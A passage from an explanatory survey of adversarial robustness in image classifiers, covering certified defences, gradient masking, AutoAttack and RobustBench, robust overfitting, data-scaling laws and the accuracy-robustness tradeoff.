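- The optimiser moves only along the set of orthogonal matrices, so the weights never leave it.

Training must also produce wide margins, since otherwise the certificates are valid but cover only a tiny radius. With L = 1, certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a margin above 0.2. Developers often subtract a fixed amount from the true class's logit during training, which keeps the loss high until the margin is wide enough. Prach and Lampert argue that the amount of training data limits these networks more than their design does. The standard attention layers of transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at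 radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the third approach and replaced convolutions with shifts of the image features, which also preserve length. This let them train networks with up to 2 billion parameters. On ImageNet at an l_2 radius of 1, certified accuracy rose to 22.4%, from 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million parameters.

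The table puts their best networks beside the fixed-noise smoothing results that Sun and colleagues report. All the radii are l_2.

| Dataset | Radius | Method | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% |
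| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 73.49% | 28.58% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% |

Smoothing is well ahead on ImageNet at radius 1.0. It also does better on CIFAR-10 at 0.42. Its certified accuracy there is 57.02% at radius 0.5, and certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows, so it must be at least 57.02% at 0.42. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the smoothed classifiers first remove noise with a large pretrained image generator, need thousands of passes per image, and give certificates that hold only with high probability. LipNeXt's certificates hold with certainty and take one pass.

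These figures can be compared with the l_infinity results only indirectly, through the l_infinity certificate that each l_2 certificate implies. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives a perturbation of l_2 length 0.43, so the smoothed classifier with 57.02% certified accuracy at l_2 radius 0.5 has at least that certified accuracy at l_infinity radius 2/255, where AD-CERT has 65.08%. At l_infinity radius 8/255, the corresponding l_2 length is 1.74. Smoothing with σ = 1.0 certifies only 7.32% of images at l_2 radius 1.75, while AD-CERT directly certifies 35.84% at l_infinity radius 8/255.

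## How is the robust risk of a trained network measured, and how low has it got?

Attacks can underestimate the robust risk but never overestimate it, because they may miss errors but every error they find is real. Robust accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, while certificates give a lower bound. Croce and colleagues use only attacks for RobustBench because the upper bound is usually much closer to the true value.

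Running several attacks lowers the upper limit on robust accuracy, because an image counts as robust only if all of them fail. Suppose two attacks each break 40 of 100 images, with 30 in common. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they break 50 images and lower it to 50%.

### Gradient masking

Some defences resist PGD only because their gradients give it no useful direction, which is called gradient masking. For example, if a network first rounds every pixel value to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels, a tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD doesn't move. But the network is still vulnerable. If pixel values are spread evenly, about 44% of them lie within 8/255 of a rounding threshold, and crossing a threshold changes the rounded value by 36/255.

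*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They were all claimed to withstand white-box attacks, but none offered certificates. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker, for one of three reasons.

| Why the gradient fails | How the attacker gets round it |
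|---|---|
| One step, such as rounding, has no useful derivative | Run the step as usual, but replace it with a smooth function, often the identity, when computing the gradient |
| The defence changes the input at random | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| The defence runs a long loop, so gradients vanish or explode | Search only among inputs that the loop leaves unchanged |

With these techniques, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Four of the seven were claimed to be robust on CIFAR-10 at an l_infinity radius of 0.031 (about 8/255), but their accuracy fell to between 0% and 9%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy, in line with its published results.

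The same paper lists warning signs of gradient masking:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterated one.
- An attack that doesn't use gradients does better than one that does.
- Random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack misses.
- A larger radius doesn't make the attack more successful.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change the image without limit.

Developers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that the signs don't cover every case. Some developers still miss even the masking that existing tests would reveal. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examined a recent defence and found a "spiky" loss surface, with many local maxima where a gradient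 attack can get stuck. Two standard tests would have given strong evidence that the original evaluation was unreliable.

### AutoAttack

Developers who test their own defences have to choose an attack, a step size and a number of steps, and a poor choice makes the defence look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

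1. Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy takes 100 steps, starting with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stalled. It then continues from the best point found.
2. APGD on a ratio of logits aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, again for nine target classes.
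4. Square Attack changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses the network's scores but no gradients, and can try 5,000 changes.

The second attack is there because cross-entropy gradients can vanish. Scaling up all the logits can raise a margin from 1 to 1,000 without making the network any more robust. Each wrong class then has a probability of at most exp(−1,000), which a computer stores as zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. Croce and Hein avoid this by dividing the margin by another difference between logits:

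loss = −(true logit − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For the cat image with logits 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0, this loss is −1.0/3.0, or −0.33, and multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change it. The loss becomes positive when a wrong class has the highest logit. The version that targets a chosen class has a slightly different denominator.

The next table shows why AutoAttack needs more than one attack. It gives the accuracy of four networks on CIFAR-10 at l_infinity radii of about 8/255.

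| Network | Accuracy its developers reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and others | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and others (2019) | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Wang and Zhang (2019) | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Xiao and others (2020) | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

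The second network had vanishing gradients, and its accuracy under the cross-entropy attack alone stayed close to its clean accuracy of 81.30%. On the fourth network, FAB found no errors beyond those on clean images. The attack without gradients did best there, which is one of the warning signs.

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks. For 48 of them, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the developers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was within 0.03 points of the one from an attack that needs much more computation. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test but don't claim that it finds the worst case. It was still in use in November 2026, when Pan found that FAB and Square Attack broke no images that APGD hadn't already broken.

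### The rules of RobustBench

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a fixed radius. Its rules exclude networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that make random choices, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each input. These exclusions largely match the three causes of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues identified. The rules could exclude some good defences, but Croce and colleagues preferred a narrower list with reliable scores.

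The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the developers' results. AutoAttack flags results that may be unreliable, and the maintainers then try attacks adapted to those networks. They invite outside researchers to do the same. A separate column gives the lowest accuracy anyone has found. For the top CIFAR-10 network in March 2021, accuracy was 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the best known attack, a difference of two images in 10,000.

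### Measuring every radius at once

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, with no fixed limit on its size. If the smallest perturbations for three images are 3/255, 7/255 and 12/255, robust accuracy is 100% at a radius of 2/255 and 33% at 8/255. One run per image gives the whole curve of accuracy against radius. Like any attack, it can miss a smaller perturbation, so the curve is also an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

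In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined seven such attacks and tested them on 30 robust networks, with 1,000 images each. They measured computation in queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one. Starting with no attacks, their program repeatedly added queries to whichever attack gave the largest improvement per query. They used 17 networks to build the combinations and kept the other 13 for testing.

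With 12,000 queries per image, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test networks at the standard l_2 radii, lowering accuracy by 1.5 points more on average. For l_infinity, they matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13, and AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. AutoAttack therefore seems hard to improve on for l_infinity, at least with gradient attacks.

The l_2 advantage comes from networks trained for other norms, so it matters less for RobustBench than it first appears. On the four CIFAR-10 networks trained against l_2 perturbations alone, AutoAttack and the new combination gave accuracies within 0.1 points of each other. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, which had 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new combination at an l_2 radius of 3.

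The curves also show how much a ranking depends on the radius. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten l_2 radii on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. Under l_infinity on ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places. The researchers therefore propose ranking networks by the area under the whole curve. This avoids choosing one radius, but it gives weight to large radii that a particular user may not care about.

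Developers can also save computation with this method, because more queries can only lower a network's curve. If a new network's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older network's after 12,000, they can skip the other 8,000 queries on the new network.

Scionis and colleagues judge each combination against the best result from their own pool of attacks, and that result may be far from the worst case. This seems to matter most for l_0, which counts how many values change. Their l_0 combinations rely mainly on an attack called σ-zero. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that σ-zero and another attack failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images as a combination of attacks designed for a fixed number of pixels. All the attacks in the pool also use gradients, so they can't reliably test a defence that masks gradients.

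### The best scores

The table gives the most robust network in each RobustBench ranking, as Bunzel listed them in July 2026. All four use MeanSparse, which is added to a network after training. The "before" column comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the method.

| Test and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy before MeanSparse | Robust risk is at least |
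|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 73.71% | 24.72% |
| CIFAR-10, l_2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 84.97% | 12.72% |
| CIFAR-100, l_infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.67% | 55.22% |
| ImageNet, l_infinity, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | 59.56% | 37.88% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best network in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests had a robust accuracy of 59.53%. The record was 66.58% by March 2021, 71.07% in 2023 and, before MeanSparse, 73.71% in 2024. Bunzel notes that the newest network in RobustBench dates from 2024, so the ranking may not reflect later progress.

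Much of the rise came from larger networks, longer training and synthetic images. The WideResNet-94-16 in the table, a convolutional network with unusually wide layers, was trained on 300 million synthetic images for 10,000 epochs, compared with 50 million images and 2,000 epochs for an earlier leading network.

#### MeanSparse

Amini and colleagues argue that values close to a unit's average carry little information about the class, but that attackers can still exploit small changes to them. MeanSparse removes those changes:

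1. Freeze the trained network and run the training images through it once.
2. Before each activation function, record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every channel, which is the set of outputs from one filter.
3. Replace any value within ασ of μ with μ itself, and leave all other values unchanged.
4. Try several values of α, and keep one that raises robust accuracy with little loss of clean accuracy.

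For a channel with a mean of 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.4 and α = 0.25, every value between 0.1 and 0.3 becomes 0.2. An adversary who moves a value from 0.15 to 0.29 has no effect on the output.

On one leading CIFAR-10 network, α = 0.25 raised accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy from 73.87% to 74.74% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.03 points, but α = 0.5 lowered accuracy under attack to 72.37%. The pass through the training images took less than two minutes.

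MeanSparse's developers acknowledge that it has the same weakness as rounding, because its output is constant within the band around the mean and the gradient there is zero. They tested an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with α = 0.2, to check whether gradient masking explained the gain.

| Attack | Before MeanSparse | With MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | 49.12% | 50.37% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 51.56% | 53.89% |
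| PGD adapted to MeanSparse | 51.56% | 53.56% |
| Square Attack | 57.37% | 60.30% |

The adapted attack is designed to avoid changing the values that MeanSparse would replace, but it lowered accuracy by only a third of a point. The gain under Square Attack can't come from masked gradients, since that attack doesn't use gradients. Accuracy under APGD kept falling as the radius grew, reaching 13.41% at 16/255. MeanSparse gave an ordinarily trained network almost no protection (0.01% accuracy at 4/255), so it doesn't stop gradient attacks from working.

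However, the records improved by only 1.6 to 2.6 points, and a modest weakening of the attacks could account for part of that. The adapted attack changes the loss but doesn't replace the flat bands with the identity when computing gradients, which is how Athalye and colleagues attacked rounding. Amini and colleagues ran the adapted attack only on the small network, and Scionis and colleagues did not include MeanSparse in their 30 networks. The figures from before MeanSparse are therefore a safer guide to what adversarial training has achieved.

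#### Vision transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another, whereas convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image. Transformers already led on ImageNet, where Swin-L is one, but earlier attempts on CIFAR-10 had not matched WideResNets. At the AAAI conference in 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported better results in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained with ten-step TRADES, mostly on synthetic images, and made three main changes to an existing WideResNet recipe:

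- They replaced stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser, with one called Lion. With the usual optimiser, a mid-sized transformer reached only 75.06% clean accuracy, compared with 94.35% with Lion.
- They lowered the TRADES weight β from 5 to 3 on CIFAR-10, which raised both clean and robust accuracy slightly.
- They trained for up to 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000.

The Lion optimiser improved a WideResNet's robust accuracy by only 0.11 points, so it alone doesn't explain the transformers' lead. The next table compares networks trained on the same 50 million synthetic images and tested on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255.

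| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Switching to a transformer of similar size added about 1.5 points of robust accuracy, and training it five times as long added another 2.8. The WideResNet-94-16 used for the current record was also trained for 10,000 epochs, with more and better synthetic images, and reached 73.71% without MeanSparse. The transformer therefore probably has a small advantage over WideResNets.

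On CIFAR-10, the best transformer's robust accuracy is 0.31 points below the MeanSparse record, a difference of 31 of the 10,000 test images, and its clean accuracy is about two points higher. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, its counterpart has 44.07% robust accuracy, 0.71 points below the record, but its clean accuracy is 82.45%, compared with the record holder's 75.13%. Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their networks themselves. Their best CIFAR-10 network isn't among the 98 in Bunzel's l_infinity list, where the highest clean accuracy is 95.23%, so its score lacks the independent check that RobustBench provides.

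## Why does robustness on the training set carry over poorly to new data?

Adversarial training lowers the robust risk on the training images, but developers want a low robust risk on images the network has never seen. The difference between the two is the robust generalisation gap:

gap = robust risk on the population − robust risk on the training set

Experiments use test images to estimate robust risk on the population. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared robust accuracy on training and test images for networks trained against l_infinity PGD. On MNIST the gap was small. On CIFAR-10, a wide network classified nearly all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. It classified about 87% of clean test images correctly, so it generalised fairly well without an attack.

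### A model in which one example can be enough

Schmidt and colleagues study a two-class problem simple enough to solve. Each input has d features, and its label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The features follow a normal distribution with mean yθ and standard deviation σ, where θ is an unknown list of d numbers of typical size 1. They let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), so in high dimensions the class is hard to predict from any one feature but can be identified from all of them together.

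A simple learner averages y·x over n training examples and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is the corresponding entry of θ plus noise of typical size σ/√n. By the dual-norm formula, an l_infinity adversary can lower the true class's score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Suppose there are 160,000 features, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, σ is 10 and ε is 0.25. The table shows the scores divided by the number of features.

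| Training examples | Average size of a weight | True class's average score | Worst fall | Error on clean inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.003% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 | almost 0% | 23% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | almost 0% | 0.002% |

After training on one example, the classifier's weights are mostly noise. This noise largely cancels on a clean input, so the classifier is almost always right. But an adversary can exploit every weight, whether it reflects θ or noise.

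More examples reduce the noise. The number needed to protect against a given ε is proportional to ε²σ², which here means ε²√d. With 16 times as many features, the learner needs about four times as many examples for robustness, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy.

No learning algorithm can do much better, since Schmidt and colleagues prove that the robust error is always close to 1/2 if n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d. For the proof, they draw the entries of θ from a standard normal distribution. Given the training examples, a new input from class 1 then follows a normal distribution around some vector z, and one from class −1 follows the same distribution around −z. If no entry of z is larger than ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract z from the inputs of class 1 and add it to those of class −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier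 can do better than random guessing.

With one example and σ = 10, the entries of z are typically about 0.1, and the largest of 160,000 is about 0.46. An adversary with ε = 0.5 can therefore usually merge the classes without knowing anything about the classifier.

The number of training examples needed for robustness depends on the data. If every feature is exactly 1 or −1, a classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding each feature to the nearer value, and one example can be enough for robustness. MNIST is close to this case, and adding a fixed thresholding layer to MNIST networks greatly reduced the number of training images they needed. Thresholding made no clear difference on CIFAR-10.

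### Features too faint to survive an attack

Prach and Lampert construct a problem in which the number of examples needed grows exponentially with d. Every feature except the last is randomly 1 or −1, and an unknown rule assigns a label to each combination of these features. The last feature is tiny, and its sign always matches the label.

An ordinary classifier can rely on the last feature alone, but a small perturbation can erase that feature. A robust classifier has to use the rule that links the other features to the label, and if the rule has no pattern, it can be learned only from examples of each combination. With 23 features, the other 22 have about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. The average robust error is then at least 49%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

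CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert split its images into 3,072 principal components, directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The components after the first 512 contain about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on these alone reached about 85% test accuracy. The first 16 contain 72% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on them reached only about 43%. On images that combined the first 16 components with those after the first 512, ordinary training gave 86% accuracy and robust training gave 35% robust accuracy. Much of the information that generalises seems too faint for a robust classifier to use.

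They also trained networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds on subsets of CIFAR-10, keeping the total computation fixed. Doubling the number of images raised certified accuracy at an l_2 radius of 36/255 by about 5 percentage points. Extra computation on the same images helped much less. One network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at a radius of 1, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain its poor results on test images.

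### What learning theory adds

In ordinary two-class learning, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) works for every data distribution, given enough examples, if the available classifiers have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that the robust version of ERM can fail even when the VC dimension is 1.

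One construction starts with many inputs of class 1 whose perturbation balls don't overlap. For each subset of these inputs, there is a classifier that outputs −1 at one point in each of the subset's balls and 1 everywhere else. No two classifiers output −1 at the same point. Any subset of the inputs can be exactly the set on which a classifier makes robust errors, so its robustness on the training inputs can't be used to predict its robustness on the others.

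In one version of this construction, a learner that must choose from the available classifiers has at least a one in seven chance of choosing one with a robust risk above 1/8, even though another has a robust risk of zero. Combining such constructions gives a single set of classifiers for which no number of examples is enough for such a learner to reliably achieve low robust risk.

In the simple construction, a majority vote of any three classifiers makes no errors because no two are wrong at the same point. Montasser and colleagues prove that a suitable vote works for every set of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, although the number of training examples required may grow exponentially with that dimension. The vote usually lies outside the original set.

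Adversarial training searches within a fixed set of networks, so these results mean it lacks a guarantee that ERM has. They don't show that real networks behave like the contrived classifiers. The voting algorithm is impractical because it has to handle every possible perturbation of each training example.

A different kind of bound uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a set of functions can match random coin tosses on n examples. Higher complexity allows a larger generalisation gap. Take linear classifiers whose weights have an l_2 length of at most W. An l_infinity adversary can lower the margin by up to εW√d, which adds at most

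εW√d / (2√n)

to the complexity. Keeping this term fixed requires n to grow in proportion to ε²d. Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, report that bounds of this type, for linear classifiers and neural networks, can't avoid depending on the input dimension. *Does Order Matter* (2026) adds that avoiding it takes further assumptions about the problem.

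The formula explains little of the gap of about 50 points on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255 the extra term is 0.87W/√n, which adds only about 3% to the usual bound on the ordinary complexity, about 28W/√n for images with typical pixel values of 0.5.

Viallard and colleagues bound a quantity that is easier to handle than the robust risk. They sample several perturbations of each input and count an error if any of them makes a weighted majority vote misclassify the input. Developers can minimise these bounds directly during training. But as with random noise, a low sampled risk is little evidence of a low robust risk unless the samples closely resemble the worst perturbations.

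### Robust overfitting

Training an ordinary deep network for longer rarely harms its test accuracy, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training often reduces robust test accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 8/255, they lowered the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

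This is called robust overfitting. It is more gradual than catastrophic overfitting and also affects networks trained against multi-step attacks. The table gives robust accuracy on test images.

| Dataset | l_infinity, best | l_infinity, end of training | l_2, best | l_2, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 61.0% | 54.4% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
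| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The ImageNet figures come from publicly released robust networks that Rice and colleagues trained further.

Wider networks had higher robust accuracy at both their best and final checkpoints, but the gap between the two remained. Smoother learning rate schedules only lowered the peak. The simplest remedy is to stop training early. With early stopping alone, plain PGD training reached 57.7% robust accuracy under the attack from the TRADES paper, compared with 56.6% for TRADES. Many apparent improvements in training methods may therefore have come from choosing a good checkpoint.

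Rice and colleagues then tried standard remedies for overfitting on a smaller, 18-layer network.

| Remedy (CIFAR-10, l_infinity, 8/255) | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, using 1,000 held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% (when stopped) |
| l_1 penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| l_2 penalty on the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout, which blanks out part of each image | 53.3% | 51.2% |
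| Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images without human labels | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Only training with the extra images clearly beat early stopping, and this required a well-chosen checkpoint because robust accuracy fluctuated widely late in training. The "best" column also makes every method look slightly better than it is, since the checkpoints were chosen using the test images.

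#### Why do networks get worse?

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* attributes the decline in robustness on new data to the network's reduced reliance on features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help a network tell cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise the "truck" logit on a picture of a car. Learning such features reduces the loss early in training, when it is high. Later, the network can lower its training loss by relying less on wheels and more on details found only in cars. It also memorises training images along with their perturbed versions.

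In one CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108 of 200. The features used for different classes overlapped more then than at epoch 70, and much less by the end. The explanation that robust accuracy falls because the network discards these shared features also fits the finding that overfitting is mild at a perturbation size of 2/255 and worse at 8/255, where a shared feature adds more to the loss. It also fits earlier work in which robust accuracy rose from 41% to 48% when the network was trained on another network's output probabilities, which can assign some probability to "truck" for a picture of a car. However, the evidence from real networks is mostly correlational, and the proof that larger perturbations eliminate shared features uses a synthetic data model.

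*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points to two other factors: memorising training examples that the network can't classify robustly in a way that generalises, and a sharp loss landscape, in which small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot. The paper describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. Robey and colleagues' explanation, a mismatch between cross-entropy and the error count, could also contribute.

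### Training on more images

The 500,000 extra images came from a larger collection of small photographs. Following a method that Yair Carmon and others proposed in 2019, an ordinary classifier guesses a label for each image, and the robust network then trains on the images with those guesses. Ordinary classifiers are accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, so most of the guesses should be right. Robust training seems to need many more images than ordinary training, but people don't have to label them all.

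Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, later supplied far more training images. Zekai Wang and others (2023) used up to 50 million synthetic images and reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Image quality also matters. Researchers measure it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match.

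Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach could go. Their 238 training runs used networks with 6 to 316 million parameters, mostly on 5 to 100 million synthetic images with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.5. They fitted formulas to the TRADES loss on attacked test images at 8/255. For N parameters and D training images of perfect quality, one of the fits is

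L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

The first two terms shrink slowly. Halving the first takes a network about 18 times as large, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. The last term, 0.48, remains however large the network and dataset become, and lower-quality images increase it.

In these runs, robust accuracy was close to 1.26 − 0.75L. The next table uses this formula to convert the predicted losses into accuracies for two levels of image quality. These are for a 40-step PGD attack, which gives accuracies about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does.

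| Training images | 10^25 arithmetic operations | Unlimited computation |
|---|---|---|
| From a leading 2024 generator (FID 1.76) | 80% | 84% |
| Perfect quality (FID 0) | 86% | 90% |

The best network in a study by Bartoldson and colleagues took over 10^21 operations to train and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations even with unlimited perfect images, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The estimate extrapolates from the study's results by almost nine orders of magnitude, so the exact figure is unreliable, but matching humans through more computation alone looks very expensive.

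The formulas were more immediately useful for dividing a training budget. The exponents for N and D are almost equal, so both should grow at about the same rate as the budget increases. By this standard, Zekai Wang and others had used too large a network for their data. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more images and got 71.59%. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%.

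### How well do people do?

The predicted limit of 90% could reflect a flaw in the training method or in the test. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked images and then the clean versions. Their average accuracy was about 64% on the attacked images, 25 percentage points lower than on the clean ones. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the attacked images correctly.

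Assuming people would also label the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy is 90.46%, close to the limit the formula predicts. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most participants made the same mistake as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

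This weakens the assumption that every CIFAR-10 image keeps its true label throughout a ball of radius 8/255. It also suggests that 100% is the wrong target for this test. But even on the valid images, the network scored 17 points below people.

The human accuracy of 90.46% is a rough baseline, because it comes from three people who worked on the study and assumes a perfect score on nearly three quarters of the images. AutoAttack also generated the perturbations to fool the network. An attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further, so the figure isn't a robust accuracy in the sense used for networks.

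### Scaling since 2024

The best CIFAR-10 score has risen by less than two points since this study, which is consistent with the forecast of slow progress. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still cites the plateau near 90%. However, the formulas describe only WideResNets trained in one way. Wu and colleagues' vision transformers have a small advantage, which suggests that changing the architecture can shift the curve.

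Scale looks more helpful for text classifiers, where attackers change pieces of text instead of pixel values. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much adversarial training it took to cut an attack's success rate to 10%. Larger models needed more compute for this, but it fell as a share of pretraining compute, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. When training used a weaker attack, no model reached the target.

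## How much ordinary accuracy does robustness cost?

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary ones. In the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Researchers disagree about whether better training and more data could eliminate this loss or some of it is unavoidable.

### A model in which the cost is unavoidable

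Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. It has two equally common classes, labelled 1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its negative otherwise. Many weak features each follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and a small mean of the same sign as the label.

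Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.02 for class 1 and −0.02 for class −1. The sign of any one feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 does not change the means but reduces the standard deviation to 0.01. Each mean is then two standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 97.7% of the time.

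An l_infinity adversary with ε = 0.04 can shift every weak feature against the label, which changes each one's mean from 0.02 to −0.02. Their average then predicts the label correctly only 2.3% of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.96 at worst, so its sign doesn't change.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
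| Best combination for clean inputs | 99.2% | 9% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the strong feature is right 95% of the time and ε is at least twice the weak features' mean, any classifier with a clean error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

The 19 comes from the strong feature, which is right 19 times as often as it is wrong. When an example of class 1 has a correct strong feature, the attack makes its weak features look exactly like those of class −1. The example is then indistinguishable from a clean example of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that labels the attacked example correctly must get the clean one wrong, so each point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

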